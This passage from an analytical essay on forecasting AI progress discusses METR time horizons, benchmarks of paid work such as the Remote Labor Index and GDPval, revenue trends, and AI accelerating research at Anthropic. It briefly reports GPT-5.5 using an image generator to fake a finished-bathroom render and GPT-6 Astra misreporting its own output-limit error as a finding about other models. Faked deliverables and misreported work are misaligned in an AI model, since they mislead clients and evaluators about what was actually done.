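As before, *h* is the 50% horizon. A model has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long as *h*, and a 12.5% chance of completing one three times as long. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data reasonably well, although it uses only one number per model and METR's curve uses two. The table compares the two curves for GPT-5.

| Success rate required | Longest task on METR's curve | Longest task with a constant failure rate |
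|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

Both 99% figures are inferred from curves rather than measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But both curves imply that the 99% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon. In Ord's model, it is always 1/69 as long, so an AI that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

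That is only a delay, because in this model halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. A factor of 69 is about six doublings, which would take two years at four months each or three and a half years at seven. METR has found very similar growth in the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher levels. A forecaster who accepts the trend but needs 99% reliability would therefore add only a few years to the forecast.

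The two curves differ most on long tasks. For a 16-hour task, METR's curve gives GPT-5 a 17% chance of success, while the constant-failure-rate curve gives it less than 1%. GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon also show that the simplest version of Ord's model is wrong. If failures were random, six attempts at a task with a 50% chance of success would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

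A modified version of the model can explain this. Suppose a long task is a chain of smaller steps, and an AI model can't do some kinds of step. Longer tasks are more likely to contain at least one such step, so average success still falls with length, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. If this version is right, a business that learns which tasks an AI model can do may get much higher reliability on those tasks than the average curve suggests, though retrying the others will seldom help.

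### Running out of hard enough tasks

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. METR warns on its time horizons page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

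To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. The original suite had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argued that 14 tasks had largely determined the debate in 2025, and that developers could easily train for them, even by accident, because their topics were published. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 that January, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

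Models caught up within weeks. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the suite, and that many of the human times for the longest tasks were guesses. The point estimates imply that horizons doubled every two and a half months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The doubling time would be five weeks at the upper end of the Opus 4.6 interval and five months at the lower end.

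Because there are so few long tasks, the estimate also depends on results that should barely matter. Lewis shows that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Adding longer tasks would help, but it would take a lot of human work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so 100 tasks of 40 hours each would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. The new tasks would also not stay useful for long. If horizons double every four months, the best models will reach tasks four times as long as their current horizon in eight months. Nguyen and Fithian add that beyond the present limit of about 30 hours, the time a task takes people may not predict its difficulty for AI in the same way. Week-long tasks could be barely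 harder for AI than day-long ones, or far harder.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to what a human-level researcher does, but models still perform below the range the tasks can measure, so the results give forecasters no trend to extend.

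For checkable software tasks, uncertainty about models' current ability changes a forecast less than one might expect. The next table shows how many months after spring 2026 a model would reach a milestone of one working month (167 hours) at 50% reliability. The rows use METR's estimate for Mythos Preview and the two ends of that estimate's interval.

| Horizon in spring 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
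|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 15 | 19 | 30 |
| 16 hours | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| 55 hours | 6 | 7 | 11 |

Even the slowest combination gives late 2028, but every cell assumes that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate. Measurements this imprecise are bad at detecting a change in that rate. If the doubling time lengthened from four months back to seven, horizons would grow 3.3-fold in a year instead of 8-fold. Those outcomes differ by a factor of 2.4, while the interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of 6.5. Unless METR's longer tasks narrow that interval considerably, a return to the old pace could go unnoticed for a year or more.

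## Whether there is a trend in economically useful work

The longest records of AI ability come from tests, mostly of programming, mathematics and science. Premise 4 holds that ability measured in this way carries over to work someone would pay for. Many sceptics think the case for short timelines fails here, and their argument has four steps:

1. To forecast when AI will do some kind of work by extending a trend, a forecaster needs past measurements of that kind of work.
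2. Test scores are not measurements of paid work.
3. Until recently, the few direct measurements of paid work were close to zero.
4. Forecasts of human-level AI within a few years therefore extend a proxy, and depend on a guess about how the proxy converts into work.

Ramani and Wang made an early version of this argument in a 2023 essay. They proposed judging AI by its effect on productivity, because real work may depend on tasks that nobody thought to include in a test. They also warned that the hardest tasks limit the total gain. If AI made writing a hundred times faster but did nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size, because writing is a poor substitute for construction.

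The researcher Ege Erdil made the argument most directly in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2025. He asked "which trend do we extrapolate?" and found no benchmark of AI's ability to automate remote work. Extending the trend in labour's share of American income, which does measure the economy, would put automation a century or more away. He thought people with very short timelines were extrapolating from their sense of how impressive AI had become, without knowing how impressive a system must be to do most jobs.

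By February 2026, there were benchmarks of paid work, and the sceptical argument had narrowed. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on three of them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks were so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession.

The first step is too strict. A forecaster can reasonably extrapolate a proxy if separate evidence shows how it translates into useful work, and a score stuck at zero would not show when it was about to rise. But the sceptics are right to ask for that evidence, and the second and third steps depend on what direct measurements now show.

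### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure paid work directly. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as a set of 240 real freelance projects that took professionals more than 6,000 hours and span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

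An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

| Published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
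| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first three figures appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last is Anthropic's own figure, as given in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which puts Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. Some reports gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining ones.

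In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six projects. Thirteen months later the best agent succeeded on about 99. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but changes in the test could explain some of it. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the project reached its spending limit. The Center did not report rerunning the older models under these conditions. It also raised the spending limit from $50 to $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

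Better models clearly matter too, since Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8% with nearly the same equipment. But nobody can say how much of the rise since October 2025 came from the models alone. Businesses can also buy the better equipment, so the combined figure is still the right measure of what AI can do in practice.

The rate has doubled about every three months, which can't continue because two more doublings would take it past 100%. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate instead, the best agent would pass 90% around August 2027 and 99% in the late spring of 2028. A straight line through the first and last scores reaches 90% in early 2028. Forecasters can now extend this trend, but it is a poor one because it rests on four readings taken under changing conditions.

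Human judges are still necessary because AI judges score work too highly. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until its scores for earlier models matched those of human judges, then tried it on newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the picture of the finished bathroom. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are bad at that kind of computer use.

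Acceptable work also has to be cheap enough to be economically useful. The average project was worth $600. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every attempt, each acceptable result would have cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950. With the same spending per attempt and Fable 5.2's success rate, each would have cost about $360. The true costs were lower because most attempts did not reach the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

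### The same model at 71% and at 2.5%

AI models score much higher on other tests of professional work. OpenAI built GDPval in 2025 from tasks in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's result with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the person on nearly 48% of tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so on 70.9%.

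GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with paid professionals, so the difference in scores must come from the kind of work and the standard for success. A GDPval task typically requires a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the relevant background is supplied. Remote Labor Index projects are complete commissions, often involving 3D models, video or sound, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

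At the end of 2025, a forecaster would have thought AI was close to doing most office work if they used GDPval, but that it had barely started if they used the Remote Labor Index. Success at one kind of paid task is a poor guide to success at another, so the second step of the sceptical argument also applies in part to tests of paid work.

In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take a professional several hours, while the larger Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing tasks by their share of national output, as GDPval does, because many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their test covers only fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. That makes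 sense for comparing new models, but premise 4 is about nearly all cognitive work, and a test limited to the most promising fields would make AI look closer to doing that work than it is.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements, but the output on every task would still have needed revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing.

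In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 therefore fell short on the regular work of a small research organisation, even though it could complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects.

### Programmers with and without AI

Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to test whether AI made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task, and the developers took 19% longer when it was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

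Sceptics often cite this result, with good reason, because it measured real work and showed that people can be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders them. But it covered a narrow case. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add, and many had little practice with the tools.

In METR's follow-up, which began later in 2025, the estimated speed-up was 1.2-fold for developers who had returned from the first trial and 1.04-fold for new recruits. Neither was clearly different from no effect. The AI Futures Project considered these estimates when setting its uplift figures.

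The two trials make a very short series, from a 19% slowdown to a modest speed-up. A longer series is hard to produce. In the follow-up, for example, many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial missed the tasks where AI's effect is largest.

### How much to spend on an agent before hiring a person

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that avoids this problem by measuring agents and people separately. For a problem with a numerical goal, METR plots improvement against money spent, with one curve for an AI agent and one for people. Agents tend to make quick gains and then stall, while people keep making progress, so the curves cross. The budget at which they cross is the agent's expenditure horizon, and the agent is better value than a person only below it.

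METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then ran agents starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, and the best expenditure horizon was about $3,000.

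At METR's price for human work, $3,000 pays for about 20 hours of a contributor's time, or a 1.2% improvement. That is a small contribution to a contest in which people had already cut the time 31-fold. METR judged that agents working alone did not yet have a dramatic effect on this kind of research.

Running an agent for longer than 20 hours, or running it many times, doesn't help. METR's explanation is that an agent finds only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, running it again mostly turns up nothing new.

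The estimate is rough. METR's agents spent 70% to 90% of their budgets on experiments, which was probably wasteful, and the maintainer of the contest would have accepted only about 70% of the best models' changes. The measure also leaves out people working with AI, which is how most programmers use AI. Still, the horizon rose from zero for the models of August 2025 to thousands of dollars for their successors within a year. Like the Remote Labor Index, it had only just begun to rise above zero.

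### Revenue

Revenue provides a longer record. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since companies presumably pay more for AI when it does more for them. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

Some of that acceleration comes from adding the two companies' revenue together. Todd puts OpenAI's usual growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If Anthropic has a tenth of the combined revenue, the total grows about fourfold a year. If it has half, the total grows nearly sevenfold, although neither company has sped up.

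Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 144% the quarter before. Sustained for a year, those rates would multiply revenue by 4.7 and 35. The slower rate matches the already very fast growth that Todd found for the leading developers together in 2025. Todd had predicted in the spring that the surge could not last because there were not enough chips to serve the demand. Revenue alone can't show whether growth slowed because customers wanted less or because Anthropic had too few chips.

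Erdil questioned whether revenue growth reflects better models. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent chip, roughly the world's output per person. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although models had become far more capable. On that evidence, revenue was growing because companies had more chips to rent out, and better models had not made each chip more valuable.

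Erdil's observation no longer holds for Anthropic, the developer whose revenue grew fastest. Its quarterly revenue rose 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, while its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so its revenue per dollar of compute roughly tripled. One company's figures aren't enough to establish a trend for the whole industry, especially since Anthropic was taking customers from a rival.

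Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much useful work AI does. A customer might pay for AI and get little from it, and a company whose rivals offer cheap open models may charge far less than its product is worth. Forecasters also can't tell from revenue growth which tasks AI completes. They can extrapolate the revenue trend, but they have to decide how much revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

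### Extrapolating to the world's wage bill

Erdil explicitly took $20 trillion a year as the revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work. About 60% of American output goes to labour, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion if other countries had the same mix of jobs. Erdil reduced it to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer jobs that people can do remotely.

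He chose Nvidia's revenue as the series because the company sells most of the chips used for AI and publishes its accounts every quarter. Its revenue was about $160 billion a year at the start of 2025. Reaching $20 trillion would take a 125-fold increase, or seven doublings. He extended the exponential trend and estimated that this would take seven to eight years.

But Nvidia's revenue since early 2023 also fitted a straight line, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion each year. At that rate, the remaining $19.8 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil thought this was much too pessimistic. He preferred a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% on a straight line. That curve gave an estimate of about 20 years.

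Nearly two years later, Nvidia's revenue was much closer to the exponential than to the straight line. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, about twice the level of a year earlier. That is a yearly rate of $463 billion, whereas the straight line had implied about $300 billion by then and the exponential almost $500 billion. This does not count against Erdil's preferred curve, which slows mainly in later years.

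The table compares Erdil's dates with those the same three methods give for the new figures. The middle row assumes that the next doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before. The bottom row assumes that every year's increase equals the past year's, about $235 billion.

| How revenue grows | Date from Erdil's 2025 figures | Date from late 2026 figures |
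|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling at a steady pace | 2032 or 2033 | 2032 |
| Each doubling takes longer | about 2045 | about 2041 |
| Adds the same amount every year | 2270s | about 2110 |

The range is more than a century narrower but still far too wide to be useful. The method reduces the question to whether growth slows, which can't be determined from the revenue figures. Erdil's reason to expect a slowdown was the history of internet companies. Their revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

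One commenter on his post fairly objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what AI produces. If the chips turn out to earn less than they cost, the series will have measured spending driven by investors' hopes. The revenue of AI developers is a more direct measure of the work and gives earlier dates. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so revenue growing 4.7-fold a year would reach $20 trillion in under four years.

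The revenue target is just as uncertain as the trend. AI would probably earn less than the full wages of the people it replaced, because competition between developers would push prices down. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the wages, the target would be $2 trillion, which Nvidia would reach in about two years at its current pace. Revenue of $2 trillion wouldn't prove that AI had automated all remote work, but this calculation can't rule it out.

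Erdil's second method assumes that AI will at first need about as much computation as a brain to do the same work. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, all the world's brains perform nearly 10²⁵. Nvidia's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, about 2,000 times less. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, if chips kept getting cheaper, spending $10 trillion a year would buy ten times the computing power of all the world's brains. He thought it sensible to expect AI's work to outweigh people's at that point.

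The 20-year estimate depends on how fast spending grows. If the world's AI compute tripled every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration of the leading developers' growing share, it would match that of all human brains in about seven years, or around the end of 2031. Erdil's two methods therefore both give dates in the early 2030s if present growth continues and much later ones if it doesn't. Extrapolations of effective compute also depend on whether present growth continues.

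Although he is labelled a sceptic, he gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years.

### The rest of the economy

So far these gains have barely shown up in most companies. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is rising gradually.

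The share of companies reporting an effect in McKinsey's survey could stay flat even if the companies that already benefited made large gains, because the question is only whether there was an effect. But a flat share does suggest that the rapid growth in AI revenue comes from a limited group of buyers who spend more each year. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Writing software is one of the things AI does best, and software is easy to test.

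Statistics on the whole economy are less informative than they seem, because both sides should expect weak productivity figures at this stage. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had changed earnings and hours by less than 1% in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, which was strong evidence against large early effects. In 2026 Anthropic's customers paid it at a yearly rate of $68 billion. If they gained five times what they paid, the benefit would be $340 billion, or about 0.3% of world output, which is too small to stand out from normal variation in productivity.

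The freelance market that the Remote Labor Index draws on shows some signs of change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing company Upwork published in November 2026, found that clients were asking for different services and new mixes of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients seem to be changing what they hire people to do rather than ceasing to hire them.

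The evidence for a trend is much stronger where computers can check the work. Models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, though METR points out that the amount of code produced is hard to translate into research productivity. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Some of these achievements are worth a great deal of money.

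Whether the sceptical claim is true therefore depends on when it was made. It was correct in 2023, when Ramani and Wang had almost no direct measurements of AI doing paid work. When Erdil wrote in 2025, revenue was growing quickly, but he knew of no test of whole remote jobs. The first Remote Labor Index results, published that October, put the best automation rate at 2.5%, so the claim still held for completed work. By November 2026 it no longer held, because revenue had grown several-fold a year for three years and the best automation rate had risen 16-fold in thirteen months.

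Brand and Burnham's narrower claim still holds. The rising series cover self-contained tasks with a clear brief, and no comparable series exists for whole jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI if AGI means a system as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

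### Why usefulness has lagged behind test scores

People who accept that there is a gap between test scores and economic effects explain it in different ways, and each explanation implies a different forecast.

Slow adoption is the most familiar explanation for the gap. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in American industry until 1920. Computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. If adoption were the main obstacle, AI would already succeed when someone gave it a real project, but in October 2025 it nearly always failed. Slow adoption can't have been the main reason for the gap then, though it explains more of the gap as success rates rise. It also implies that AI's economic effects would keep growing for years even if models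 stopped improving.

If poor reliability is the obstacle, the change would be more sudden. Hong and colleagues suggest that meeting 65% of a task's requirements has little economic value, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake, and that companies will hand over the task once AI meets nearly all the requirements. If a project has ten independent requirements, raising the success rate on each from 65% to 95% raises the share of completed projects from about 1% to 60%. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen roughly as this explanation predicts. Epoch AI's experience with basic charts also fits. It removed them from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right at the first attempt, and it now partly automates making them.

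If reliability is the main obstacle, forecasters should expect AI to become economically useful late and then quickly, so near-zero measurements of its usefulness are weak evidence that human-level AI is far away. This is the best answer to the sceptics of 2025, and later events have supported it.

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the missing ability is learning on the job. Employees become valuable over months by absorbing feedback and learning how their workplace operates, while a model begins each task knowing only what is in its training and instructions. Ramani and Wang made a related point about tacit knowledge, which experts have never written down and sometimes can't. If this explanation is right, models should score well on self-contained projects and do much worse in established jobs. METR's first trial fits this pattern, since the developers knew more about their projects than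 AI could easily learn. The graphic that Fable 5.1 produced for Epoch AI also fits, since it was cluttered even though the model had many examples of the organisation's clean style.

This explanation also leaves the sceptics' case strongest, because AI systems could score close to 100% on the Remote Labor Index and still lack accumulated knowledge of a workplace. The index tests freelance work, and a freelancer who has never met the client lacks that knowledge too.

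The fourth explanation is that developers can train AI most effectively on tasks that a program can check. If so, progress should be fast in mathematics and programming and slow in design, planning and judgement. Epoch AI found this pattern in its own tasks, and METR found it when it gave models open-ended research problems. But the Remote Labor Index includes many design, video and architecture tasks, which no simple program can grade, and success there still rose quickly in 2026. AI may therefore still learn to do hard-to-check work, but months or a few years later. The automated judge that overrated GPT-5.5 still ranked the models in almost the right order, so even a flawed judge might be useful for training.

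These explanations also differ on the role of task length. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons, the source of the most quoted trend in AI, would therefore have been a poor guide to which freelance projects AI could complete.

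Few existing tests can distinguish poor reliability from an inability to learn on the job, because both make AI fail at real work today. A useful experiment would give an agent a long series of projects for the same client, with feedback after each one, and compare its improvement with a new freelancer's. If reliability is the main problem, the agent should do about as well on the first project as on the twentieth, and newer models should do better on both. If learning is the main problem, the freelancer should improve more than the agent over the series, even if the agent does better on the first project.

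## What happens to the extrapolation when AI does AI research

Automating AI research matters more to the case for short timelines than automating any other work, because it would change the growth rate that forecasters extrapolate. If AI helps researchers find better algorithms sooner, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute both grow faster than their past trends. The resulting better models can then help even more. A forecast based on the old trend would underestimate progress, even if all its measurements were right.

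### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation. With experimental compute as a second input, it takes this form:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*ᵃ × *X*ᵇ ÷ *A*ᵝ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the combined research labour of people and AI, and *X* is the compute researchers have for experiments. The exponents *a* and *b* set how much each input matters. A power of *A* allows for ideas becoming harder to find, as in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues.

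AI affects growth in *A* through *L*. When *A* rises, models get better and do more of the research, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. Growth speeds up if the first effect is larger and slows down if the second is. The table holds the number of human researchers and the compute for experiments fixed. It sets *a* to 0.55, a value Ryan Greenblatt has proposed, and β to an invented 0.5, so each tenfold gain in efficiency makes further progress about 3.2 times as hard.

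| Increase in research labour for each tenfold gain in *A* | Growth rate after one tenfold gain | Growth rate after three |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 0.77 times the original | 0.45 times |
| 8× | about the same | about the same |
| 20× | 1.6 times the original | 4.4 times |

In the last row, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Even fully automating research would not guarantee this, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI's labour grows.

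Progress fades in the first row only because the table holds the other inputs fixed. If staff and experimental compute kept growing as before, progress would settle at about 4.3 times its rate without AI's help. A company whose progress has doubled in speed may therefore have a feedback loop that is very useful but will never cause runaway progress.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the ECI raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents came out, and found that it had been rising.

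### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then looked for the loop inside Anthropic, a leading developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

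The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

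METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life".

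Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the matter. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR disclosed possible pressures on it, including a job offer from Anthropic that one team member declined. A colleague reviewed that person's work.

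Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

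These estimates make it less likely that METR misunderstood what it saw, but they are not independent confirmation, since METR and Anthropic looked at much the same data.

### How much faster researchers must be working

A doubling of overall progress implies that the people doing the research sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure in three steps.

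1. If training compute and algorithms each supply half the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute does not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
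3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about tenfold.

Tenfold here means that researchers would get as much done in a day as they otherwise would in ten. Hiring nine more people for each researcher would achieve less, because people in large teams have to wait for one another and share information.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. Earlier estimates were much lower. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR (2026) in May reported a median threefold speed-up, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold rise in the value of their work. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in the spring. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought even that was very unlikely, if it meant that AI was as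 useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast.

Another estimate starts from the amount of code people write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate by how much. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with code. In the simplest economic model, their output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

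That result hardly depends on how well code can replace a researcher's other work. If code is a poor substitute, people would spend less time coding as it got faster, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to write eight times as much code. The time freed for other work would raise total output 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, people would spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold hourly speed-up would explain the eightfold increase, and total output would rise about threefold.

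The result depends on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. In METR's trial of early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks, though with ten programmers the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for this by dividing eight by 1.8 gives 4.4. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also build things they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents work, and some write more code because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks about 2.5-fold is reasonable, since AI probably helps with other work too. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

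With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a 2.5-fold speed-up for researchers makes algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply half the growth in effective compute, overall progress speeds up only 1.3-fold, far less than a doubling.

Kwa's estimate is for spring and Cotra's is for autumn. If both are right, the speed-up roughly quadrupled in about five months. That would be extraordinarily fast, so at least one estimate is probably far off.

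The timing of the speed-up also affects whether the loop can sustain itself. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year on METR's chart, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). If a tenfold speed-up for researchers built up over a whole year, each point raised their productivity by about 8%, well below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues think is necessary. If it built up over six months, each point raised their productivity by about 17%, just above that threshold.

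### Whether experiments are the limit

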